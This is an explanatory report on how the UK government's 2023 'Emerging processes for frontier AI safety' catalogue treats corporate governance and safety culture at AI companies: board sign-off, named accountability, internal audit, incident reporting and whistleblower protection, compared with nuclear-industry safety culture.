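# Governance and culture in the UK's 2023 "Emerging processes for frontier AI safety"

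## How the UK came to ask AI companies for their safety policies in 2023

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is a catalogue of safety measures for companies that build the most capable AI models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 27 October 2023, days before the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. It groups 42 practices under 9 processes, which are broad areas such as model testing or cyber security. Also on 27 October, the government published the safety policies that seven AI companies had written at its request.

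Most of the catalogue concerns technical work. A smaller part deals with how a company governs itself: who answers for a decision to train or release a model, who inside the company can object, and how outsiders can check that the company follows its own policy. DSIT defines "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. In 2023, only a handful of firms made such models.

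### A White Paper and no statute

In March 2023 the government published its AI Regulation White Paper, a consultation document setting out what ministers called a "pro-innovation" approach. They proposed that existing regulators apply five principles for AI, each in its own field, without a new AI statute. Two cabinet ministers later told the competition regulator that this approach made use of the regulators' expertise (Donelan and Badenoch, 2024, *Letter from DSIT and DBT Secretaries of State*).

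The medicines regulator had already published a roadmap for AI in medical devices, and the nuclear regulator was piloting a "sandbox", a controlled setting for trying out new technology. But general-purpose models fit badly into regulation by sector, because they belong to no single regulator's field. In a statement to Parliament on 19 September, the UK government's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers acknowledged growing concern about frontier models. They also postponed their reply to the White Paper consultation, which had drawn more than 400 responses, until they could take account of the summit. In the autumn of 2023, the government had no rules of its own for frontier developers and had not decided whether to write any.

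Earlier in 2023, the UK government had set aside £100 million for an expert taskforce led by Ian Hogarth, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Formal talks with other countries and AI companies had begun on 4 September. The government set five objectives for the summit. It asked companies for their policies in support of one of these, which was to work out what measures individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer.

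### The White House commitments of July 2023

The seven companies whose policies the UK published had already made public promises in Washington. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet of 21 July, contains eight pledges by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed, for example, to let independent experts do some of the testing of their systems before release, and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to steal to copy a model. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

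None of the eight pledges covers when a company should hold back a model or stop training it. Microsoft (2023) came closest, in a longer list of promises it made separately the same month. It promised to support a licensing regime for highly capable models and to write a safety plan before it began to train one, though such a plan falls short of a fixed limit.

### The September letter and the replies

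Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, wrote to the companies in September 2023 to ask for their safety policies. Her department's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, and Google DeepMind's reply (2023) both date the request to that month. No UK law obliged the companies to answer, and after the summit the government told Parliament that it had worked with them and encouraged them to publish.

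The letter is missing from the UK government's *Policy Updates*, the list of documents on the summit website, so the replies are the best guide to its contents. They differ on how many areas of safety and responsibility it covered. Google DeepMind described a request about seven areas, but Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) has nine. Microsoft also counted nine in its reply, as did the government on the page where it collected the replies, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety: companies AI safety policies* (2023).

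Nine is very probably right. Google DeepMind's reply covers all nine subjects under eight headings, because the company combined vulnerability reports with the monitoring of misuse, and it adds a section called "AI for Good". The wording of the headings also supports nine. Google DeepMind, OpenAI (2023) and Meta (2023) all wrote about vulnerabilities "found after model release" and about "priority research and investment", phrases that do not occur in the catalogue. They probably took these phrases from Donelan's letter, since three companies are unlikely to have chosen the same words independently. It is unclear where the 7 came from. It may be a slip, or the letter may have grouped the subjects differently.

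Anthropic replied in a letter dated 5 October, 22 days before the catalogue appeared. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, dates Meta's reply to 20 October and OpenAI's to 26 October. That same day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body that would test advanced models. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) described it to a House of Lords committee as the Taskforce's permanent successor. The catalogue and the company responses came out on 27 October.

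The companies therefore answered a letter rather than the finished catalogue, which came later. DSIT says it shared the document with them before publication but gives no date, so they may or may not have had time to adjust their replies. Anthropic's published headings follow the catalogue more closely than Meta's or OpenAI's do, which may mean that Anthropic retitled its answers before posting them. So if a company's response doesn't mention a particular practice, the company may have rejected it, or Donelan may never have asked about it.

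The sources also differ slightly on the number of companies. DSIT's press release lists six, omitting Inflection, while the government's page of replies lists all seven.

### What the catalogue contains

DSIT wrote that many leading companies had committed in July to six of the nine processes. The table pairs each process with the White House pledge closest to it in subject. "Red teaming", in the second row, means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.

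| Process | Practices | Nearest White House pledge, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Responsible capability scaling | 7 | None |
| 2. Model evaluations and red teaming | 4 | Internal and external testing before release |
| 3. Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | Sharing information on risks; public reports on what systems can and cannot do |
| 4. Security controls including securing model weights | 8 | Cyber security and safeguards against insiders |
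| 5. Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | Helping outsiders find and report flaws |
| 6. Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | Watermarks or similar marks on AI content |
| 7. Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | 4 | Research on risks to society |
| 8. Preventing and monitoring model misuse | 6 | None |
| 9. Data input controls and audits | 4 | None |

The table omits one July pledge, in which the companies promised to build AI that would help with problems such as cancer and climate change. DSIT said it had added misuse monitoring and data controls because risk management would probably need more than the companies had promised so far. It put responsible capability scaling first, as a framework for deciding when the other measures apply. That section also includes the main practice on governance, a subject on which the companies had made no joint pledge when the UK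 made its request.

### Responsible capability scaling

Under responsible capability scaling, a company sets risk thresholds in advance. These are risk assessment results that trigger a set action, such as adding safeguards or pausing. The company then assesses a model's risks and compares the results with its thresholds. DSIT wanted companies to assess risks before training as well as before release, because an unreleased model can still leak or be stolen. It gave the example of a company that aims not to release a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. Each threshold should be concrete enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it.

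The company commits in advance to specific safeguards for each threshold. After putting them in place, it assesses the remaining risk, since they may prove too weak. If a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company should be prepared to halt training or restrict access to a model already in use. DSIT advised warning customers early that this could happen. It also recommended small or reversible releases before large ones, and considered open-sourcing, the free publication of a model's weights, irreversible.

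DSIT acknowledged that this scheme relied on a young science of testing AI models, and that no set of tests was likely to catch every risk. It suggested buffer thresholds, set deliberately low so that a company acts before its model reaches the dangerous level. It also wanted companies to weigh other evidence, such as expert forecasts and odd results from exploratory work. Much still depends on judgement, often by people whose employer would like to release the model.

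Risk governance is therefore important. It is the arrangement of roles, reporting lines and checks by which an organisation finds, judges and acts on risk. The last of the seven practices under responsible capability scaling covers both risk governance and external verification, which means any way for outsiders to confirm that a company follows its policy. Safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in an organisation's daily work, is harder to put into a procedure. DSIT defined neither risk governance nor safety culture in its list of key terms.

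The idea of responsible capability scaling was only weeks old as a published policy. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, traces the idea to METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and especially to the researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic worked with METR on the first company policy of this type, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and published it on 19 September 2023. METR published a more general proposal later that month. Such policies are now called frontier safety frameworks, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

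Christiano, one of the idea's main authors, was also advising the government in the weeks before the catalogue came out. The ministerial statement of 19 September, the day the RSP appeared, lists him as a member of the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board. There is no record of how much he had to do with DSIT's text.

DSIT's press release said that several companies were already putting responsible capability scaling into action. This was a generous description, since only Anthropic had published a full policy of this type by October 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board to review releases above a capability threshold, but OpenAI was still developing its framework, and Google DeepMind called its own work exploratory.

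### Authorship and legal status

The catalogue lists no individual authors. DSIT thanked nine organisations for commenting on drafts, discussing research questions and proposing practices. Five are based in Britain: the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for Long Term Resilience, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the British Computer Society. The other four are American: the RAND Corporation, the Alignment Research Center, the Future of Life Institute and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

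DSIT also thanked four academics from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI: John Tasioulas, Nigel Shadbolt, Caroline Green and Jeremias Adams-Prassl. It did not record who had proposed which practice. DSIT did not include the companies in these thanks, but said separately that they had seen the document before publication.

DSIT said the catalogue "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". It was for information only, as a reference for companies writing their policies and for anyone reading them. DSIT said companies would be best placed to decide which practices applied to them, and warned that some practices might prove technically infeasible or undesirable.

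The wording is less clear about how far the government endorsed the contents. DSIT wrote that it was not suggesting any particular combination of policies, but a few paragraphs later it suggested two processes beyond the July commitments. It also hoped the catalogue would help readers understand what good policy might look like. A company could ignore any of the 42 practices without breaking a rule, but critics could now compare its policies with an official list.

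## What the catalogue asked of boards, named officers and internal checks

Practice 7, the last under responsible capability scaling, covers how a company governs its own decisions. It is a little over 100 words long, and in it the UK government recommended "robust internal accountability and governance mechanisms, alongside external verification". DSIT made other governance requests elsewhere in the catalogue, and several of them are more concrete.

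### What happens when a model meets a threshold

DSIT began by recommending accountability mechanisms with "clear processes" for taking the right action once a model meets a threshold. In a company, this would be a written procedure for sending any test result above the threshold to a particular person within a set time. That person would either confirm that the promised safeguards are in place or stop the work. Without a procedure, managers may set a sensible threshold and start to argue about whether it was too strict only after their model crosses it.

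A written procedure is easy to produce and is weak evidence of what people do under pressure. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach, yet its staff left known flaws unpatched and attackers exploited them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite the case as an example of oversight that seemed sound in its documents. They suggest that auditors look for documented occasions when a company's safety framework halted or materially changed a decision about a model. A company whose models have never met a threshold would have no such occasions to show, so a rehearsal might be its best evidence.

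The wording of this request is slightly loose. Practice 7 refers to "capabilities thresholds", but earlier in the same process DSIT told companies to set risk thresholds, which take existing safeguards into account. A model can become much better at hacking without crossing a risk threshold if the company's filters are good enough. DSIT probably meant the same thing by both terms, but a company could choose whichever suited it.

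### Board sign-off

DSIT's first example of an accountability mechanism is "board sign-off for the responsible capability scaling policy". A board oversees a company's managers. It can replace the chief executive or change how the company handles risk, according to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), a paper on risk management in AI companies. Directors who vote for a scaling policy take responsibility for its thresholds. If later changes also need a board vote, managers cannot quietly loosen a threshold when their model crosses it. But DSIT did not mention later changes, so a board could approve only the first version.

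DSIT suggested that boards sign off on the policy, but it did not propose that they approve individual models. A director who voted for the policy might therefore first learn of a model's release from the news.

The obvious evidence of sign-off is a minute of the vote and the version of the policy that the directors approved. Gomez and colleagues also want auditors to see unredacted minutes that record directors' challenges, and a risk appetite statement, which sets numerical limits on the risks the company will accept. An auditor could then compare actual releases with those limits and check whether any release went ahead despite a safety concern recorded as unresolved in the minutes.

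For some companies, it is also unclear which board should give approval. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose directors also oversee advertising, phones and cloud computing. DSIT did not say whether approval should come from a board at that level or from a body more directly involved in developing the models.

### Named individuals

The other example in the same sentence is "named individual accountability for key decisions". One person answers for each decision and cannot say afterwards that a committee made it. This guards against a common failure in large organisations, where several teams review a release and each assumes that another has the authority to stop it. To prove that it has this arrangement, a company would need a written list of decisions and who is responsible for each, with signed and dated records of what those people decided and why. It would also have to show that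 they could say no, because a manager who answers for a launch but has no power to delay it can only take the blame.

DSIT did not define "key decisions", but its background notes to the same process list questions that would serve as a definition, including which models to develop, how securely to hold them, whether and how to release them, and what data to train them on. DSIT also did not say who the named person should report to. An officer who can go directly to the board is better placed to stop a launch than one who reports only to the chief executive.

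### Checks and balances inside the company

DSIT introduced its request for internal checks and balances with the words "most importantly", and ranked nothing else in practice 7. It suggested "thoughtful separation of roles within risk management" as one way to provide them.

Many industries do this with a model called the three lines of defence. The first line is the staff who build and release a product and are responsible for the risks they create. The second line is risk specialists who advise and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, employees who check whether the whole arrangement works and report to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* proposes a version for AI companies in which internal audit reports to the board's audit committee and the chief risk officer has direct access to the board's risk committee.

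Keeping the people who assess risks apart from the people who make the decisions protects against commercial pressure. Someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities will find it hard to report bad news if their own manager has promised customers a launch date. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give this as the reason other high-risk industries separate the two groups. They also treat owning a risk and challenging its owner as separate functions. DSIT's suggestions could conflict on this point, because a company might name one senior officer as accountable for scaling decisions and then rely on the same officer to check them.

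*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for the third line but concedes that it adds friction and that senior managers can capture it. The value of internal audit also depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practices. This is a serious difficulty because the field has few experts, and those best able to judge a safeguard may have helped to design it. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before staff from technical or safety teams audit their former colleagues' work.

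An organisation chart would show that a company has formally separated the roles. A record of a real disagreement would be better evidence, for example a risk assessment the product team disputed, with a note of who settled it and how.

### Verification by outsiders

Practice 7 ends with verification mechanisms, which should give outsiders "increased confidence" that a company carries out its scaling policy as intended. DSIT gave no examples of these mechanisms there. Outsiders can read a published policy, but they need access to the company to find out whether staff ran the tests on time or a manager waived a safeguard.

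The UK government went into much more detail about outside testing of models. It wanted external evaluators to have enough time, to have access to versions of the model without safety measures, to be able to train the model further, and to be free to discuss their results, with some restrictions. Evaluators with that access may well discover that a model is dangerous, but they would not normally learn whether the company's directors had read their report, or whether the person who approved the release had seen it before doing so.

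Stelling and colleagues distinguish between auditing whether a company followed its procedures, whether its safeguards work, and whether it identified the right risks. DSIT's phrase "executed as intended" best fits the first. A company could pass that kind of audit with thresholds set far too high, because the auditor would check only that it had kept to them.

External auditors may also lack context, and companies may be unwilling to show them sensitive material. For these reasons, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* recommends external audit to complement internal audit, not replace it. Gomez and colleagues describe ways to handle the secrecy problem, such as a secure environment where reviewers can examine sensitive material but not take it away.

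DSIT gave record-keeping and independent audits as examples in its summary of responsible capability scaling, but the detailed practice mentions neither. Loose editing could explain the omission, which still weakens the text for anyone who wants to hold a company to it. DSIT asked elsewhere for records of security incidents and of checks on training data, but only the summary mentions records in connection with scaling decisions.

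Auditors can do little without records. Gomez and colleagues wrote an illustrative audit finding in which a company had deleted key data under its normal retention rules before anyone could investigate an incident. Emails in which staff debated a release could be deleted the same way.

### Governance requests in the rest of the catalogue

The other requests mostly concern what a company tells the authorities and how it prepares for emergencies. The table lists the main ones and shows which parts DSIT worded as options or examples.

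| Request | Process | Optional parts |
|---|---|---|
| Tell authorities when a model meets a risk threshold, and again before release | Responsible capability scaling | None |
| Tell authorities and other AI companies who is involved in managing risk | Responsible capability scaling | A breakdown by stage, team and individual |
| Tell authorities how internal governance is set up | Model reporting | Updates every 12 months; a public version |
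| Report incidents and near-misses to authorities | Model reporting | The contents of each report; a public version |
| Have a policy on what information to share, and with whom | Model reporting | An independent panel to oversee it |
| Set up governance for withdrawing a model in an emergency | Preventing misuse | Settled approvals, grounds and timescales; dry runs |
| Make the board responsible for protective security | Security controls | None |

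The information about governance would let officials look for gaps in a company's arrangements. If they also knew who handled each stage of risk management, they could see, for instance, whether the same engineers had designed, tested and approved a safeguard. DSIT suggested that companies publish this information too, after removing sensitive details.

The UK government defined incidents fairly broadly, as any compromise of a company's security and any case in which an AI system, released or not, causes or nearly causes substantial harm. A report could give the date and place, the model involved, the people responsible for the response, and how the company might have avoided the incident. Near-misses are useful because they expose a weakness before anyone gets hurt, but companies can easily keep them quiet because there is no victim to complain.

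The catalogue was less clear about who would receive the reports. DSIT defined a "relevant government authority" as a body with an appropriate mandate to receive such information, and acknowledged that these bodies might still be under development. The UK still had no effective system for reporting AI incidents in April 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance.

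Companies have a conflict of interest when they decide what to disclose. They have good reasons to keep some findings secret, such as a method for getting a model to help with a weapon, but they can also use secrecy to hide findings that are merely embarrassing. DSIT therefore suggested that a panel of independent experts from several disciplines could guide and oversee a company's policy on sharing information, so that the company would have to justify its choices to the panel. It also warned that overly strict procedures could lead to excessive opacity.

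Withdrawing a model or returning to an earlier version disrupts every customer who has built a product on it. In an emergency, staff may waste hours finding out who can order a withdrawal or rollback. DSIT thought it might be valuable to decide in advance who must approve a withdrawal, what kinds of misuse would justify one, and how quickly it should happen. It also said periodic dry runs could help. A dry run would be good evidence for an auditor because it produces a record of the date, the participants and the time taken.

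DSIT asked companies to "ensure board-level responsibility" for protective security, which combines physical, personnel and cyber security. The request appears in a list of steps against insider risk, the danger that employees or contractors abuse their access. It is firmer than practice 7, which mentions board sign-off only as a possibility. On a literal reading, a board should take responsibility for preventing a contractor from stealing a dangerous model, but it need not approve the policy under which the company trains and sells one. The wording probably differs because the security section draws on long-established government guidance, while scaling policies were new.

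### How much the wording leaves to the company

In most of the catalogue, DSIT stated the aim as an instruction ("introduce", "establish", "provide") and then suggested ways to meet it with "may include" or "could". The instructions in practice 7 depend on words such as "robust", "meaningful", "effective" and "appropriately", and DSIT gave no test for any of them.

Practice 7 would fail the test that DSIT set for risk thresholds, which requires observers to agree. Two observers could easily disagree about whether a company has "meaningful" accountability, but they would agree about whether its board had voted on a policy or a named person had signed a decision. So the parts of practice 7 that an outsider could check most easily are the ones DSIT made optional.

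There is a reasonable case for vague wording in this area. *From Principles to Rules* used the catalogue to work out how specific future AI laws should be. It described DSIT's practices as "fairly specific" overall, but concluded that any legal duty to have a scaling policy should stay abstract for now. Its reasons were that the risks are poorly understood, thresholds are new, there are no best practices for testing dangerous abilities, experts disagree about which safeguards would be adequate, and most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. It argued that reporting duties can be much more specific, because governments know roughly what information they need and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. DSIT's requests are also firmest where they concern reports to government.

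But those arguments about the science of AI have little bearing on whether a board should vote on a policy or a named person should sign a decision. Stelling and colleagues point out that board risk committees, risk officers and internal audit have long been used in banking, nuclear power and aviation. DSIT could have recommended them without settling what AI models can do.

A better argument for flexibility is that the companies differ. Most big technology firms already have an internal audit function, whereas a medium-sized research laboratory would have to build one. But the catalogue was voluntary, so a firmer recommendation would not have forced any company to comply. A company with an unusual structure could have explained why it did something else, and readers could have judged the explanation.

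Similar language later appeared in the companies' own policies. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development. They accept that this wording may be sensible if a policy is mainly a tool for learning inside the company. It is a bigger problem if the policy is meant to help outsiders hold the company to account, because they cannot tell whether the company has followed it.

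### An invented example

In an invented example, a company called Calder plans to release a model on 15 June. Under its scaling policy, the model reaches the cyber risk threshold if it breaks into 5 of 10 simulated company networks without human help. On 1 June, while still in training, the model breaks into 7.

Suppose first that Calder has adopted everything DSIT suggested. Its policy requires a system for detecting hacking requests before a model above the threshold can proceed, and that system needs another six weeks of work. The board approved the policy months ago, and the policy names the chief scientist to decide on pauses. The testing team, which does not report to the head of product, sends her the result the same day. A separate risk team repeats the test to rule out a mistake. She then pauses training and writes down her reasons. The head of product objects, the risk team records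 his objection, and the board receives a full report.

Calder tells the government that the model has met the threshold and describes its proposed safeguards. It warns customers about the delay. It does not file an incident report, because nobody came close to being harmed and the company's security is intact. In mid-July the detection system is ready and training resumes. Once the model is finished, the risk team assesses the remaining risk, the chief scientist approves the release, and Calder informs the government again before launch. It also publishes a summary of the risks and its internal checks.

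Outside verification comes later because two weeks would have been too short. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid internal review takes six to eight weeks. The auditor reads the test results, the objection and the board papers. She also checks that the model on sale is the version the testers examined, one of the tests Gomez and colleagues propose.

Now suppose that Calder does the least that the catalogue's wording allows. The threshold is the same, but the chief executive approved the policy alone, because board sign-off was only something that accountability "may include". DSIT asked for "specific mitigations" and left the choice to the company, and at this threshold Calder's policy requires only a ban on hacking in the terms of use. That ban is already in force, so Calder has no reason to pause. The "clear process" is an email to the chief executive, who replies that the launch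 will go ahead on 15 June. Nobody tells the board. A second tester confirms the score and writes a paragraph saying that the remaining risk is acceptable. Calder counts this as separation of roles, although both testers work for the head of product.

Calder would find it harder to avoid telling the government, because DSIT attached no "may" or "could" to that request. Calder could send a one-line notice before the launch and another after the second tester's paragraph. It could also decide that no public body yet has the appropriate mandate, which a company might plausibly have argued in October 2023, before AISI existed. For verification, it publishes a blog post stating that it followed its scaling policy. A critic could fairly object that none of this is robust or meaningful. But the post would be accurate, and without an audit or published records, an outsider would struggle to discover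 how little the policy had required.

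## What the catalogue said about culture, and what it left out

The word "culture" appears twice in the catalogue, once in a passage on risk assessment and once in a passage on security. The phrase "safety culture" doesn't appear.

### The two passages on culture

The first passage is in the risk assessment practice, under responsible capability scaling. DSIT said a rigorous assessment process should, among other things, cover unlikely but severe harms and weigh a model's benefits. It should also allow for how hard it is to assess these risks reliably, "creating a culture that takes seriously the significant uncertainty" behind predictions about frontier models.

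In a culture like this, a team that finds a low risk would also explain why the finding might be wrong, and managers would not treat a clean test result as proof of safety. DSIT did not say how a company should create the culture or who should be responsible for it. The wording suggests that the culture would follow from careful risk assessment. But culture probably also affects risk assessment, because a team used to ignoring uncertainty will write overconfident assessments whatever process it follows.

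DSIT worded the second passage, on security, more firmly. Companies should train developers, system owners and senior leaders in secure AI practices, and it is "crucial to establish a positive security culture". Leaders should demonstrate good practice, and staff across a project should know enough about AI security to understand the possible consequences of their decisions. This is more concrete than the passage on uncertainty, but it is mainly about protecting AI systems from attack, and engineers could be excellent at protecting model weights and still be reluctant to question a release.

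DSIT's related requests are also mostly in the security section. It asked companies to train incident responders and give all workers security education. It wanted "clear reporting procedures" and escalation guidelines that staff can find and understand and that the company enforces consistently. It also asked for "open lines of communication" about product security inside and outside the company.

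The reporting procedures appear under insider risk, next to staff screening and a programme for noticing personal problems that may affect someone's work. They would suit an employee who suspects a colleague of copying model weights much better than one who thinks her director is ignoring a bad test result. DSIT recommended legal safe harbour (protection from legal action) for security researchers who report vulnerabilities, but nothing similar for employees who raise concerns about safety.

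The *Cyber Security Board Toolkit*, guidance for company directors from the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a good security culture as one where employees can discuss problems without fear of reprisals and incident reports do not focus on blame. It also warns that when senior leaders ask for special treatment, everyone else learns that it is acceptable to bypass the rules. This goes further than DSIT's passage, which covers the example leaders set but not reprisals or blame.

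### A comparison with nuclear safety

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it in full as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety issues the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". It divided safety culture into the framework managers set up and the way staff respond to it. The catalogue deals almost entirely with the framework.

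The IAEA's advice about attitudes applies better to AI companies than its emphasis on strict procedure, which applies only partly because a nuclear plant runs a settled design for decades, whereas an AI company builds something new every few months.

Under leadership commitment, the IAEA group expects a company to declare publicly that safety overrides production schedules where necessary. Managers should back this up, for example by telling staff worried about a delayed restart that safety comes first. The catalogue covers some of this. DSIT asked companies to prepare for pauses and leaders to set an example on security, but it did not ask chief executives to tell staff that safety comes before a launch date.

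Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also puts management first. Its *Why is organisational culture important?* says that managers' style, such as an unconscious bias towards production over safety, has even more effect than workers' willingness to follow rules. It adds that companies often make the mistake of examining only the staff below the manager who started the exercise.

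In the IAEA's account, workers with a questioning attitude ask themselves before a safety task whether they understand it, what could go wrong and what they would do if a fault occurred. In an appendix of questions for judging a plant's culture, the group asks what an operator would do on reaching a step in a written procedure that he thought was a mistake. DSIT comes closest to this in its passage on uncertainty and in its advice to take account of unexpected observations that planned tests would miss. Both encourage staff to doubt a prediction, but the catalogue does not mention doubting a superior's decision, which takes more courage.

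**Reporting without blame.** The IAEA group wants people to report their own errors, even ones they corrected immediately. It accepts discipline for gross negligence or repeated failings, but not discipline that encourages people to hide mistakes. It also asks whether junior staff can take a safety concern directly to the plant manager and whether they know they can. DSIT made no comparable request, and this is the most serious gap. Under the catalogue, companies should report near-misses to government, but managers can pass on only what their staff are willing to tell them.

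The catalogue is strongest on learning from incidents. DSIT suggested that companies share lessons from incidents with one another, publish general details, and use what they learn from industry, academia and government in their risk assessments. The IAEA group also wants managers to analyse each significant event with the staff concerned, and asks whether those staff have a say in the final report. DSIT did not discuss this.

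*Creating a culture of safety*, the UK government's guidance for the shipping industry, connects the last two elements. It says that a "just culture", which treats people fairly when they make honest mistakes, leads to good reporting, which makes learning possible. By that reasoning, the catalogue's advice on incidents will work poorly in a company where people are afraid to report them.

DSIT and the IAEA ask for similar security training, and both want staff to understand the consequences of mistakes. But the catalogue doesn't include general safety training for the people who build and release models. The HSE counts employee involvement among the six main influences on safety culture. DSIT covered it only for insider risk, where it wanted specialists from across the business to help design the programme. It recommended consulting people outside the company on risk thresholds but did not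 mention staff.

The IAEA group wants enough experienced employees for safety work to proceed "without undue haste or pressure", and asks about limits on overtime. DSIT told companies to give external evaluators sufficient time, but did not say the same about the companies' own testers, who may face more pressure from a launch date.

### What specialists were recommending in 2023

DSIT also had a recent list of governance measures to draw on. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and counted Microsoft and Meta among the companies. The team worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which later commented on drafts of the catalogue.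 DSIT also cited another paper by one team member, Markus Anderljung, so its officials very probably knew of the survey.

The team invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities, non-profits and elsewhere, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half of them worked at AI companies. Respondents rated 50 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or answered "I don't know". They could skip 20 of the statements, so some statements in the table have fewer answers. The percentages include everyone who somewhat or strongly agreed.

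| Practice in the survey | Agreed | Answers | In the catalogue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report accidents and near-misses | 96.1% | 51 | Yes, to government |
| Publish how the company makes high-stakes decisions | 86.8% | 38 | As an option |
| Commission outside audits of governance | 86.5% | 37 | "Independent audits" appear as an example |
| Have an internal audit team that reports to the board | 86.3% | 51 | No |
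| Require at least two people for critical decisions | 84.2% | 38 | No |
| Have a board risk committee | 81.1% | 37 | No |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | 78.9% | 38 | No |
| Adopt a company-wide risk management framework | 56.9% | 51 | Only in passing, under security |

Few respondents opposed any of these. One of 38 disagreed with appointing a chief risk officer, and three of 51 with internal audit. The low figure for a company-wide framework seems to reflect unfamiliarity, since a quarter answered "I don't know". Company employees were, if anything, keener than others on board risk committees and chief risk officers and less keen on internal audit, but the groups were too small for these differences to mean much.

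The survey is weaker evidence than its percentages suggest. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew and included few people from fields such as nuclear safety or aviation. They worded the statements abstractly, which made it easier to agree. For example, someone could support having a chief risk officer in principle but object to every actual proposal for the job's powers. They also did not ask respondents for their reasons.

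The team also concluded that companies needed to improve their risk governance. One reviewer doubted that the results could support this, according to the *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, which summarises two otherwise positive reviews. The objection is fair, because a survey of what experts want cannot show what companies lack. The team also based its conclusion on finding no public sign of a board risk committee, chief risk officer or internal audit team at these companies. This evidence may overstate the gap at the largest technology firms, most of which have ordinary internal audit departments.

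Still, the survey shows that these ideas were familiar and uncontroversial among specialists five months before the catalogue came out.

### The omissions

The catalogue does not mention a chief risk officer, an internal audit function or a board risk committee. DSIT could have added them to practice 7 as examples, in the same optional wording it used for board sign-off.

The catalogue also omits protection for staff who raise concerns. DSIT was closer to the specialists on this point, since none of the survey's 50 statements covers it either. When Schuett and colleagues asked what they had left out, one respondent proposed adequate protection for whistleblowers. Another suggestion was that companies promote a culture of internal critique and check whether they are succeeding. By the time of the summit, however, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), a paper from the same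 month as the catalogue, had called on regulators to make whistleblower protection compulsory.

It is uncertain how much a voluntary recommendation would have achieved. In a later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), several experts valued whistleblower protections as an early warning system but wanted regulation to require them. Others doubted that the protections work, because whistleblowers in other fields have suffered retaliation. The EU later included whistleblower provisions in its AI Act.

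A central question in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is whether whistleblower protections should cover contractors. DSIT wanted companies to screen contractors as a possible insider risk, but did not consider that a contractor might also notice a danger and need protection.

The catalogue also leaves out staff pay, as do the survey's 50 statements. The IAEA group says that rewards should not encourage high output when this compromises safety, and it asks whether a manager's attitude to safety has ever decided a promotion. At an AI company, rewards for high output might include a bonus for launching on time, or shares that gain value when a product succeeds.

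DSIT did consider incentives for outsiders, comparing the reporting of model vulnerabilities to "bug bounty" programmes, in which companies pay people who find flaws in software. Under such a scheme, an outsider could be paid for reporting a flaw after release, even if an employee had lost a bonus for delaying the release over the same flaw.

### Whether culture belonged in the list

There are reasonable arguments for saying little about culture in a document like this. The NCSC calls culture "an outcome, rather than an input", meaning leaders can encourage the behaviour that produces it but cannot order it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, cites the researcher Silbey's similar warning that engineers often treat culture like an operating system to install. The HSE says changing a culture can take several years. DSIT was compiling practices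 that companies could adopt and describe, and it called the result a "snapshot" that was "not the final word".

A request for a strong safety culture might also have produced little more than a sentence in each company's policy. Stelling and colleagues scored company safety frameworks on criteria that included "strong risk culture". They gave one company 75% on that criterion, noting that its framework mentioned embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. The score measures what the company wrote, and its engineers might describe its culture differently.

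But there are ways to check culture. The IAEA group accepted that attitudes are intangible and looked for visible signs of them, such as whether staff report errors that did no harm. The HSE offers a questionnaire on workers' attitudes to safety and recommends repeating such measurements to track progress. DSIT could have suggested an anonymous yearly survey of staff, with a summary for the board. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors judge whether a company has a culture of looking for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that audits of organisational safety are uncommon in AI.

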